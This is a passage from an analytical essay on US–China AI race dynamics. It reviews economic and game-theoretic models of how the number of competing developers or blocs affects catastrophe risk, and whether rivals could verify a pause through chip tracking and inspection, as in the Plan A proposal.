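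Published research may matter more, because each side already uses the other's ideas. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017. Nearly all such models also use residual connections, which a Microsoft team in Beijing made standard for training very deep networks in 2015. If two blocs treated AI research as a military secret, each would lose access to the other's later work. Losing research on testing and controlling advanced systems would do the most harm, since it helps both sides.

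Open models are the hardest tie to cut. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and companies outside China can build on DeepSeek's models. A government can ban its companies from using a foreign model or stop its own developers from releasing new ones, but it cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. Open models also help countries that want to avoid depending on either bloc, since a Brazilian company can adapt one without permission from Washington or Beijing. But careless or hostile users can also remove a model's safeguards.

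Cross-cutting ties can lower hostility without slowing the race. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, but the two companies still compete to release the best model. Such ties therefore do more to prevent war and sabotage than to prevent rushed safety testing. They might reduce rushing indirectly, if governments that feared each other less put less pressure on their developers, but that effect would be weaker than the one Deutsch and Singer described.

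They are also open to the kind of manipulation Wayman describes. A Chinese government under pressure over chips could offer cheap models and data centres to America's allies to try to divide them, and Washington could threaten to withhold chips from countries that accepted. The ties that give hedgers a stake in both sides would then become a source of conflict between the two powers.

### Divided attention when one winner could take everything

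Deutsch and Singer assumed that a state could give each of several rivals a modest share of its attention without much danger. They noted that their argument did not allow for radical changes in the effectiveness of weapons, and a decisive advantage from AI would be such a change. If reaching AGI first brought that advantage, ignoring the leader would be reckless, and every competitor would watch whoever was ahead.

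The idea that only part of a build-up concerns each rival also fails for AI. A warship in the Baltic cannot fight in the Pacific at the same time, so countries in Asia can safely disregard some of a European fleet. But a developer that takes the lead in AI leads all its competitors at once, so in Richardson's terms, *a* would not shrink as rivals joined. Competitors might respond only to the leader rather than to the sum of all their rivals, which would avoid the explosion in Martins's model. Even then, each of ten competitors would feel as much pressure from the leader as each of two.

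Even then, a multipolar race would keep one advantage, since the followers might pool chips and researchers against the leader. But they might not do so in time. Governments and companies would need months to agree on terms and move their researchers, and meanwhile the leader would be using its own AI to improve the next system.

Much of Deutsch and Singer's reasoning still holds if leads stay short and rivals keep catching up. The United States has led for the past few years without gaining control of anything decisive. In a race with short leads, several capable states could each have some influence. A government that fell behind on one model could still do well in chips, applications or military uses, so it would have less reason to attack the leader.

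## Models of how the number of competitors changes AI risk

Deutsch and Singer asked how the number of states affects the chance of war. Since 2013 economists and AI researchers have asked a similar question about developers who might build an AI system they cannot control. In their models, each developer chooses how careful to be. The modeller then adds a competitor and works out how those choices change. This can show which assumptions make a crowded race more dangerous than a race between two, but it cannot measure the danger of the real race.

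### Capability, safety and enmity

A lot of later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, representing its talent and resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

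*μ* determines how much a team improves its chance of winning by dropping precautions. If *μ* is 10, dropping every precaution adds one point to a score that can reach 10, so it seldom changes who wins. The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how bad a rival's success is to a team compared with a disaster. An enmity of 0 means the team does not mind who wins, and 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

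Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is that its AI becomes more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is

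1 − *μ*/(*en*)

as long as *en* is greater than *μ*, and zero otherwise. An extra team leaves the gain from cutting a corner unchanged but lowers the cost, because a team that seldom wins seldom suffers from its own carelessness. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams, 80 percent for five and 90 percent for ten.

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams, because the risk depends only on their product. Two teams with an enmity of 1 run the same 50 percent risk as five teams with an enmity of 0.4. Replacing five companies that mildly dislike losing to each other with two national projects that each dread the other's victory might therefore not reduce the risk at all. Under this model, two blocs are safer only if enmity grows by a smaller factor than the number of competitors shrinks.

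The risk also depends on what the teams know. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team only has to stay ahead of the second, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is the gap between them. The average gap is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which narrows as teams join. With *μ* and *e* again equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five, both higher than when no team knows any team's capability. This counts against Waltz's argument that two powers benefit from being able to watch each other closely, because teams in this model choose lower safety levels when they can see how close the race is.

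Adding teams can raise or lower the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take more risks than strong ones. With enmity at one half and *μ* at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. With *μ* at 6, it lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak. At that level of enmity, though, adding teams lowers the risk only when it is already about 5 percent or less.

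Reducing enmity is an alternative to reducing the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by each developer to give away part of any enormous profits, which makes losing less bad because the winner keeps less. If the winner of a two-team race with public capabilities gave half its prize to causes that its rival considered 40 percent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity would drop from 1 to 0.625, and the risk of disaster from 67 to 49 percent. Companies under one legal system might be able to enforce such a promise. The United States and China have no court to enforce it, and military power is harder to give away than money.

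### A fixed pool of resources

Researchers and advanced chips are scarce, so an additional developer has to take some of them from the others. Armstrong and colleagues do not model this, but *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of doom, a catastrophe that harms every firm whoever causes it. If more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part of its portion to speed, so the industry moves faster and less safely.

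Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which firms race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 100 to the winner and every firm loses 400 if doom occurs. With few firms and a 10 percent chance of doom, winning is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400, or 50 on average. If more firms join and the chance of doom rises to 25 percent, winning is worth −25, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while a rival goes ahead faces the same chance of doom with no prize, which is worth −100, so it keeps racing.

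In a University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy account of the paper (2026), Dziuda says that a firm in this position races because the others are racing. This helps explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology that might cause it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may want industry-wide rules out of self-interest, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure on each. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) reaches a similar result by treating deployment as an option that a developer can use now or later. In this model, rivals deploy early despite a negative expected value, and they stop only if each would bear enough of the loss from ruin itself.

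More chips and researchers per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer below the critical size and more dangerous above it. This is probably because a firm that expects to profit from AGI will spend part of any extra resources on making sure it does, while a firm that races mainly to keep a rival from winning will spend more of them on speed.

American limits on chip sales to China could then have different effects in different races. If two developers both still expected to gain from AGI, taking chips away from one could leave it with too few for safety. In a crowded race among firms that all expected to lose, the same limits would make the outcome safer. Dziuda's own recommendation is to have fewer competitors and give them enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities.

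### The racing hurdle

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, models how much faster a race becomes with each extra competitor. It covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research, which usually raises the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe may occur. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. If none occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize worth Π, and each developer also has a business worth *B*.

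Contest sensitivity, *κ*, is how strongly arriving earlier raises the chance of winning the prize. At zero, the prize is a lottery in which arrival dates have no effect, while at very high values the first to arrive almost always wins. Gan's main value is 0.075 per month, at which a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Consider one of *N* equal developers deciding whether to take an extra month. The delay costs it *r*, the monthly discount rate, because its payoff comes later. It also lowers the developer's chance of winning, which is 1/*N*, by *κ* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by the developer's expected payoff, Π/*N* + *B*, gives the proportional loss:

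*κ* × (*N* − 1)/*N* × Π/(Π + *NB*)

In return, the hazard falls. Let *V* be the hazard that the industry would avoid if every developer took an extra month. One developer's delay avoids only *V*/*N*, because it makes only that developer's system safer. The developer accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least as large as the two losses combined. Multiplying through by *N* gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

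*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*)

If all the developers agreed on one pace, none would lose ground and they would count the full benefit of the delay, so they would accept the extra month whenever *V* was at least *r*. The hurdle is higher in a race for two reasons. First, each developer ignores the hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk it creates that falls on others. With three developers, each ignores two thirds of the benefit of its own caution, which turns *r* into 3*r*. Second, the developers are competing for the prize, which accounts for the rest of the formula.

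Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent a month and the prize at three times *B*. The number of developers then has a large effect:

| Developers | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, at an agreed pace | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

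A fifth developer does not increase the danger, because four developers already devote the maximum share of their computing power, 95 percent, to capability research and the other 5 percent to safety.

With three developers, the contest accounts for 7.5 of the hurdle's 8.3 percentage points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and discounting for 0.25. If contest sensitivity were half as high, three developers would face a 49 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly less than two developers face at the original value. If it were twice as high, three would be as dangerous as four.

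The hazard externality matters more than its share of the hurdle suggests, because it multiplies every private gain from speed. In the model, removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, while removing the externality alone lowers it to 33 percent. Gan averages over the two orders of removal and attributes about 65 percent of the gap in risk between racing and an agreed pace to the contest. If a full-speed race carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest's share would fall to 44 percent.

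The table assumes that developers moving at a given pace create the same total hazard however many there are, so each of four systems is a quarter as dangerous as a lone one. Gan also tries a version with a fixed hazard per developer, where the hurdle is 7.5 percent for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three, each developer has slightly less reason to hurry because its expected share of the prize shrinks relative to its existing business. Gan finds that total risk still rises with each addition from one developer to five, because more systems can go wrong.

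One result supports Deutsch and Singer's view that ties between rivals are valuable. In the model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the agreed pace. Real developers publish late and only in part, and the model leaves out foreign competitors. Still, two blocs that kept their research secret would preserve the competition that publication weakens.

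### When fewer rivals compete harder

Gan changes the number of developers while holding contest sensitivity (*κ*) constant. People who worry about blocs expect both to change, because they think a race between two hostile states would have higher stakes than one between companies. Gan does not calculate that case, but it follows from the formula. Suppose three developers merge into two and the prize is still worth 3*B*. The hurdle for two is then 0.5 percent plus 0.6 times *κ*, which reaches the three-way race's 8.3 percent when *κ* rises about 72 percent, from 0.075 to 0.129. If *κ* rises by more than that, the two-way race is more dangerous.

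A 72 percent rise in *κ* changes the chances of winning only modestly. A developer with a one-year lead beats a single rival 71 percent of the time when *κ* is 0.075 and 82 percent when it is 0.129. A merger that started with more than three developers would survive a larger increase. But if *κ* rose to 0.169, about 2.3 times its original value, two developers would face the same hurdle as four do in the table, and they would race at the maximum however many competitors there had been before.

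A more valuable prize alone would not cancel the merger's benefit. However large Π became, the hurdle for two developers could not exceed 8.0 percent as long as *κ* stayed at 0.075. That is close to 8.3 percent, so the benefit would be small. The benefit is more robust if AI is less dangerous. With Gan's figures for a race with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, *κ* would have to slightly more than double to cancel it, because the hazard externality is a larger part of the hurdle and depends only on the number of competitors.

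Blocs could raise or lower contest sensitivity. A company that arrives second can still win back customers with a better model the next year, whereas a state that arrives second might face a rival that could disable its weapons or cut off its chips for good. But each bloc's home market would remain partly safe from the other. Chinese government agencies, for example, are unlikely to hand their work to an American company just because it is six months ahead. Contest sensitivity might therefore fall for commerce and rise for military power. Nobody has measured contest sensitivity for companies or for states.

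### Models in which two competitors are the worst case

Mattias Polborn, an economist who co-developed the fixed-pool model, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), each competitor chooses how far to loosen its safety restrictions. Looser restrictions make its technology stronger, but a catastrophe follows if any competitor passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance. In this model, a single developer is safest and two are the most dangerous. Each competitor after the second makes the race safer, as long as no competitor values winning more than it fears catastrophe.

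The models differ over whose carelessness can cause the disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's can, so a team with many rivals has little to fear from its own lack of precautions. In Polborn's model, a reckless competitor can kill everyone, itself included, whether or not it wins. An extra rival does not reduce that danger, but it does reduce the gain from recklessness, since a small step towards recklessness is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

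If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, and a competitor's odds against a rival rise with the cube of its relative strength, Polborn's formula gives a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe with two competitors, 4.5 percent with five and 2.6 percent with ten. The formula tests only whether a competitor would gain from becoming slightly more reckless. Testing larger increases as well raises the figures for five and ten to about 4.7 and 3.4 percent, but the risk is still highest with two. If strength counts for ten times as much in the contest, as it might when one side can gain a decisive advantage, the risk with two competitors rises to 42 percent.

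Polborn's result has two weaknesses as an argument for many competitors. First, it describes the best equilibrium, but total recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because nobody gains by being the only careful competitor. Second, everyone ends up as reckless as the competitor that most wants to win, since the others would rather match it than fall behind. If three newcomers joined a race between two, and one of them valued winning half as much as avoiding catastrophe instead of a tenth as much, the risk would rise from 6.7 percent to about 18 percent. In this model, extra competitors make the race safer only if none of them is much more eager to win than those already in it.

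Which model fits AI better depends on what a trailing developer can do. If the first developer to reach AGI could stop everyone else, only its precautions would matter, as Armstrong and colleagues assume. If several developers reached dangerous capabilities within months of each other, a mistake by the third could be as bad as a mistake by the first. Chinese models lag by four to eight months, which makes this second scenario plausible, at least while no leader uses its advantage to stop its rivals.

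Two competitors do not always rush to release AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares two competing firms with two that maximise their joint profit. Each firm can release its AI now or test it first, and releasing early wins a larger share of the market. Competition can make both firms release too early, and this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. But if testing reveals little and one firm's release would show whether the other's product is safe, each may wait for the other to release first.

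In this model, two blocs that developed separate technologies would have less reason to release too early than two firms using the same methods, which is a small point in favour of separation. However, Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, which rules out the loss of control that most worries the other modellers.

### The chance that any one actor takes a dangerous step

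A simpler argument for fewer competitors does not depend on how they respond to each other. It extends Oye's point that a larger group is likelier to include an unreliable state. If each of *n* actors independently has a probability *p* of taking some dangerous step, such as releasing a system that it cannot control, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each actor independently has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with two actors and 40 percent with ten. Two actors would each need a 23 percent chance to match the risk from ten. Merging three actors into two reduces the risk by less, and the benefit disappears if each actor's chance rises by about half, from 5 percent to 7.4 percent.

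The formula overstates the effect of adding developers when they make the same mistakes. If ten developers all relied on the same faulty safety test, they would probably fail together, and the chance of at least one failure would be close to the 5 percent chance for a single developer. The formula understates the effect if newcomers are less careful than established developers. It also assumes that *p* stays the same as the number of developers grows, an assumption the other models drop.

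*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams that imitate whichever strategy has done best. Unsafe teams work faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Suppose they are one and a half times as fast and the prize is close. If an unsafe team's risk of disaster exceeded 33 percent, everyone would do better if all teams were safe. But two teams would choose safety voluntarily only if the risk exceeded 78 percent.

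The level of risk above which teams choose safety on their own rises as more teams join, until no level is high enough. This is because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. Han and colleagues find that when the prize is far off, steady earnings matter more than the final prize, so safe teams do well and rules that suppress risk-taking can do more harm than good.

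When comparing blocs, *n* has to be the number of actors who can take the step without anyone else's permission. The ten leading American and Chinese companies count as ten unless Washington and Beijing control their releases. Government subsidies and protection from foreign rivals alone do not change *n*.

### From companies to blocs

Gan took the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose the contest sensitivity that made them do so. The model shows how the risk would change with two or four developers, but it cannot confirm the 75 percent figure for three, because that figure was an input.

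Some of these changes depend heavily on the assumptions. If the takeoff lasted a year or less and contest sensitivity stayed at 0.075, three developers would already race at the maximum, so a fourth would not speed them up. Gan also assumed the prize share, the discount rate and the returns to safety research rather than measuring them. In his model, more computing power does not speed up a developer's safety research, which leaves out one of the main reasons for merging developers.

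The models mostly describe companies, so they apply to blocs only by analogy. Companies care about market share and profit, while a government may fear conquest or the loss of its political system, which could push enmity close to 1. A government is also responsible for its citizens' lives, so it might fear a catastrophe more than a company whose liability ends with its assets. The first difference could make a race between blocs more dangerous than the models suggest, and the second could make it less so. RAND, an American research organisation, has built a mathematical model of international competition for AGI so that officials can compare strategies, but the model still relies on assumptions about what governments want.

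Gan and Polborn study races in which all competitors end up equally fast or equally careless, but the United States and China are not equal. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, a clear leader can be careful and still win. A two-bloc race with a wide and stable gap could therefore be safer than a close race between two or ten competitors. None of these models includes sabotage, which Copeland's argument implies is more likely if the second bloc expects the gap to grow.

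If the companies in each bloc still set their own pace, the two-competitor formula would not describe the race. The race could combine the hazard externality of ten companies with the contest sensitivity of two hostile states, which would be worse than either alone. The accord that six American AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 would not prevent this, because it does not limit speed.

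In Gan's model, each developer chooses one pace and keeps to it, so none can slow down on condition that a rival does the same. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms respond to each other as the race goes on. Under some conditions, the leader can then pause until its rival or safety research catches up, even without an outside authority to enforce the pause.

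## Models of whether two rivals can keep an agreement

Two rivals that can see and respond to each other's moves might agree to slow down together, but each would worry that the other was still advancing in secret. One of the most detailed proposals for such a deal is Plan A in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to regulate frontier AI together. They pause in 2035, when models reach the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040 after using those models for safety research.

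Under Plan A, the two governments would take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the planners expect to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Before the pause, companies would keep training models under a capability limit that the two governments would raise together. Other countries would join as observers with little say, in return for access to the AI and a share of the wealth.

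### When governments prefer restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. Whenever either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

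If both countries start at the baseline pace, one that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 16. With *c* at 10, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. With *c* at 30, neither wants to accelerate first, but each will do so if it expects the other to, since it will then lose *c* anyway. So even two governments that fear catastrophe enough not to accelerate first need a way to convince each other that they are holding back.

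Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. The countries can then keep developing carefully even when *c* is 10, provided that careful development has a higher payoff than acceleration in the rounds before then. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the payoff has to be only about 0.7 higher per round. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to be 6 higher. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI seems distant, but governments also feel the least need for one then.

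Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a halt to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would serve each state's own interest. Their model has a leader and a laggard, and either can race or pause. Racing improves a state's odds but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. Take bitter rivals, for whom losing is worth nothing, with equal capabilities and little technological uncertainty. Their formulas then give three ranges:

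- If losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust.
- Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If losing the race did a state 30 percent less harm, the 1.6 would drop to 0.8. In this model, as in RAND's, restraint depends on how much governments fear catastrophe compared with defeat. Roussel and colleagues think fear of catastrophe is growing, citing polls, expert statements and the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat by its main rival.

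Roussel and colleagues describe racing as the dominant outcome near parity. Their formulas give this result when governments fear catastrophe only as much as they value victory. But the laggard must also agree to a mutual pause, and it has more to gain from cutting corners because it would probably lose a careful contest. A laggard with a 27 percent chance of winning such a contest would agree to pause only if losing control were at least 2.8 times as bad as winning was good, compared with 1.6 times for an equal rival. On this reasoning, equal poles would accept a pause more readily than unequal ones, as long as each could see whether the other was keeping to it.

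### Two firms that can change speed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

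The economists Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in their model as an effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race worth as much to a firm as the real race, in which the risk changes over time.

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to the safe pace permanently. Either could do better by racing forever, whatever its rival did.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing can last.
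- Above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing by both breaks down, because a firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When risk is low, the firms keep racing because they lose little by taking it. In the middle range, one firm cannot bring about a slowdown alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. Each firm would pace if the other did, much as in RAND's model when *c* is high.

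Intense rivalry can, unexpectedly, help pacing last even when the risk is small. As β approaches α, each side's progress cancels the other's, so two firms racing together gain almost nothing and the lower cutoff falls towards zero. Two hostile powers may fit this case better than two companies whose market grows as they both improve. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but the firms in their model earn profits continuously and never win outright, whereas a government might expect a decisive advantage.

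Hidden capability makes pacing harder. If each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag of *L*, when the rival releases its model, a firm can race unseen for that long and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps even if its rival starts racing on finding out. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, reducing the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 shortens the longest tolerable lag by about 85 percent. Rivals that see only moderate danger therefore need to learn of each other's progress almost immediately. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let outside evaluators such as METR track their unreleased models. American and Chinese developers would need an evaluator that both governments trusted.

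### How long a government has to respond

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures the same problem in months. In Gan's example, a leader and a follower six months behind it both halt capabilities work but continue safety research, and the follower might secretly break the halt.

The calculation begins with catch-up time, the number of months the follower would need to draw level with the halted leader. The follower progresses through its own research, at speed *a*, and by absorbing the leader's methods, which closes a share δ of the capability gap *G* each month. If *a* stays constant, catch-up takes

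ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months.

At first, about 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's methods. This help shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs about 12 months to catch up from six months behind.

During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every year. A secret programme launched later therefore moves faster, and the time it needs to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, although the visible gap hasn't changed. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If inspectors find the cheating within that window, the leader can restart before it loses its lead.

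Monitoring then has to make cheating unattractive. In Gan's illustrative units, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from a race and 3.2 from a secret, unanswered advance. A country caught in time gets 1.0. Cheating loses its advantage when the chance of being caught within the window reaches 32 percent, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. As the window shrinks, inspectors need to find cheating faster to keep that chance at 32 percent, and faster detection costs more.

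Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's assumed cost, spending 1.5 gives a 32 percent chance of detection only while the window is at least 6.9 months. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9, and afterwards at least one country would rather race than pay. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts through month 31.8. By then, the planned three-year pause is due to end before a cheat could catch up.

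| Case | Response window at the start, in months | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research | 12.0 | 25.5 |
| Follower relies less on the leader's methods (41 percent of its initial progress) | 7.6 | 2.5 |
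| Follower has the leader's computing power | 4.4 | Never starts |
| Equal capability and computing power; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |

Gan's estimates in months depend on the payoffs he assumes, which he says no evidence guides. He also sets a low standard for deterrence, requiring only that cheating be unprofitable on average. A 32 percent chance of detection meets that standard, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Holding that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring from the start, about three and a half times what either country would pay for. A race also remains possible throughout, because each side will race if it expects the other to.

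In this model, fear of catastrophe makes both countries want a deal but weakens the threat that enforces it. In Gan's simulations, a full race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. Facing that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than race, and the follower would know it. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation is then worthwhile only until month 10.4. In RAND's model, danger does not weaken the threat to race, because once one country accelerates, both incur the full *c* whether or not the other follows. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once, so neither can respond to cheating.

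### Evenly matched rivals

Balance-of-power theory treats equality as a source of peace, because neither side can expect to win a war. Gan's results suggest that equality also makes it harder to hold rivals to a pause. A follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could start, because it would require a catch-up time of only 3.5 months.

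When two rivals have equal capability, whichever one cheats moves ahead on the first day, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is harmless. If a secret advance is decisive only once it creates a 12-month lead, modeled cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is enough, cooperation never starts. So whether two equal rivals could keep a pause depends largely on how quickly a lead in AI turns into power, which nobody has measured.

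The United States has far more AI chips than China, and under Gan's formulas this difference makes it easier for a deal to start. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, it would have to trail by at least 11.6 months for a deal to start with equal computing power, but by only 4.9 months with a quarter as much. With a seventh as much, roughly China's position judging by AI chips sold since 2022, it would have to trail by about 3.5 months. Estimates of China's actual lag range from four to eight months.

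American chip controls could therefore make an agreement easier to police but also make China less willing to keep it. If the leader expects to have 55 percent of the control over advanced AI after a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last month in which cooperation is worthwhile drops from 18.9 to 10.8. A policy that slowed Chinese research without making China expect a worse place in the world would help most, but it is hard to see how Washington could manage that.

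Gan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about the effect of equality between rivals. Equality makes a pause more acceptable when each side can see what the other does, but it leaves less time to react when they can't. Governments can hide training runs and new methods, so Gan's concern about reaction time seems more pressing for AI, unless inspection improves a great deal.

### Plan A against the clock

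Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, far longer than any pause in Gan's main example. If his equations held for five years, the follower's catch-up time would fall to little more than a month by the end. Matched safety research and cheaper inspection would help, but neither would come close to sustaining a five-year pause.

Gan assumes that a cheat can secretly use all the computing power it would have used in a race. Plan A would limit this by placing inspectors in nearly every data centre, which would leave a secret programme with about 1.5 percent of the chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners estimate that such a programme would need more than a decade to become decisive. New chips would go to audited sites, so the hidden stock would not grow with the legal one.

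Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the legal chip stock would still be there if one government expelled the inspectors. After years of chip building, both countries could start a much faster race than the one they had avoided. Someone who already expects disaster without a deal has little to lose by taking this risk. Someone who instead puts the chance of disaster without a deal at 10 percent, and thinks a chip shortage would otherwise have slowed the race, could conclude that a failed Plan A would be worse than no plan.

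The proposed safeguard is to make the new chips easy to destroy. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, each country could hold a switch that disables the other's chips. They could also build data centres in third countries, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without bombing its homeland. It is doubtful that either government would give its rival the power to destroy its most valuable industry. The same summary puts the cost of inspection equipment at 0.1 to 1 percent of each new data centre, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A bigger obstacle may be the secrets that inspectors would learn, which Gan leaves out of his monitoring costs.

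Better algorithms could also weaken the deal. Astral Codex Ten warns that a deal based on tracking chips would become impossible once modest hardware could train dangerous AI. Plan A is meant to slow such progress, and it requires companies to publish their research so that neither side can hide a breakthrough. A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that someone might publish a method efficient enough for almost anyone to use. Lukas Finnveden replied that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could run it secretly. Publication would make it easier for two rivals to trust each other, but it would also give them more parties to worry about.

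### What a third party would change

Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to leave less room for a pause, though they model only two. Gan's formulas suggest why. Suppose a third equal country joins, so that each expects a third of the control over advanced AI instead of half, and nothing else changes. Cooperating is then worth 1.9 to each country and racing is worth 0.6, but an unanswered secret advance is still worth 3.2. Monitoring needs a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat instead of 32 percent, and each country will pay slightly less for it. The deal would require a response window of 14.4 months, but only 12 months are available at the start.

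Halving the cost of monitoring would solve only part of the problem. The required window would be 7.2 months, but a country that discovered cheating would get a payoff of 0.6 whether it restarted or stayed paused, so its threat to restart would no longer deter anyone. This extension to three countries is crude, because a third country would also change the risk of catastrophe, and countries could join forces against a cheat.

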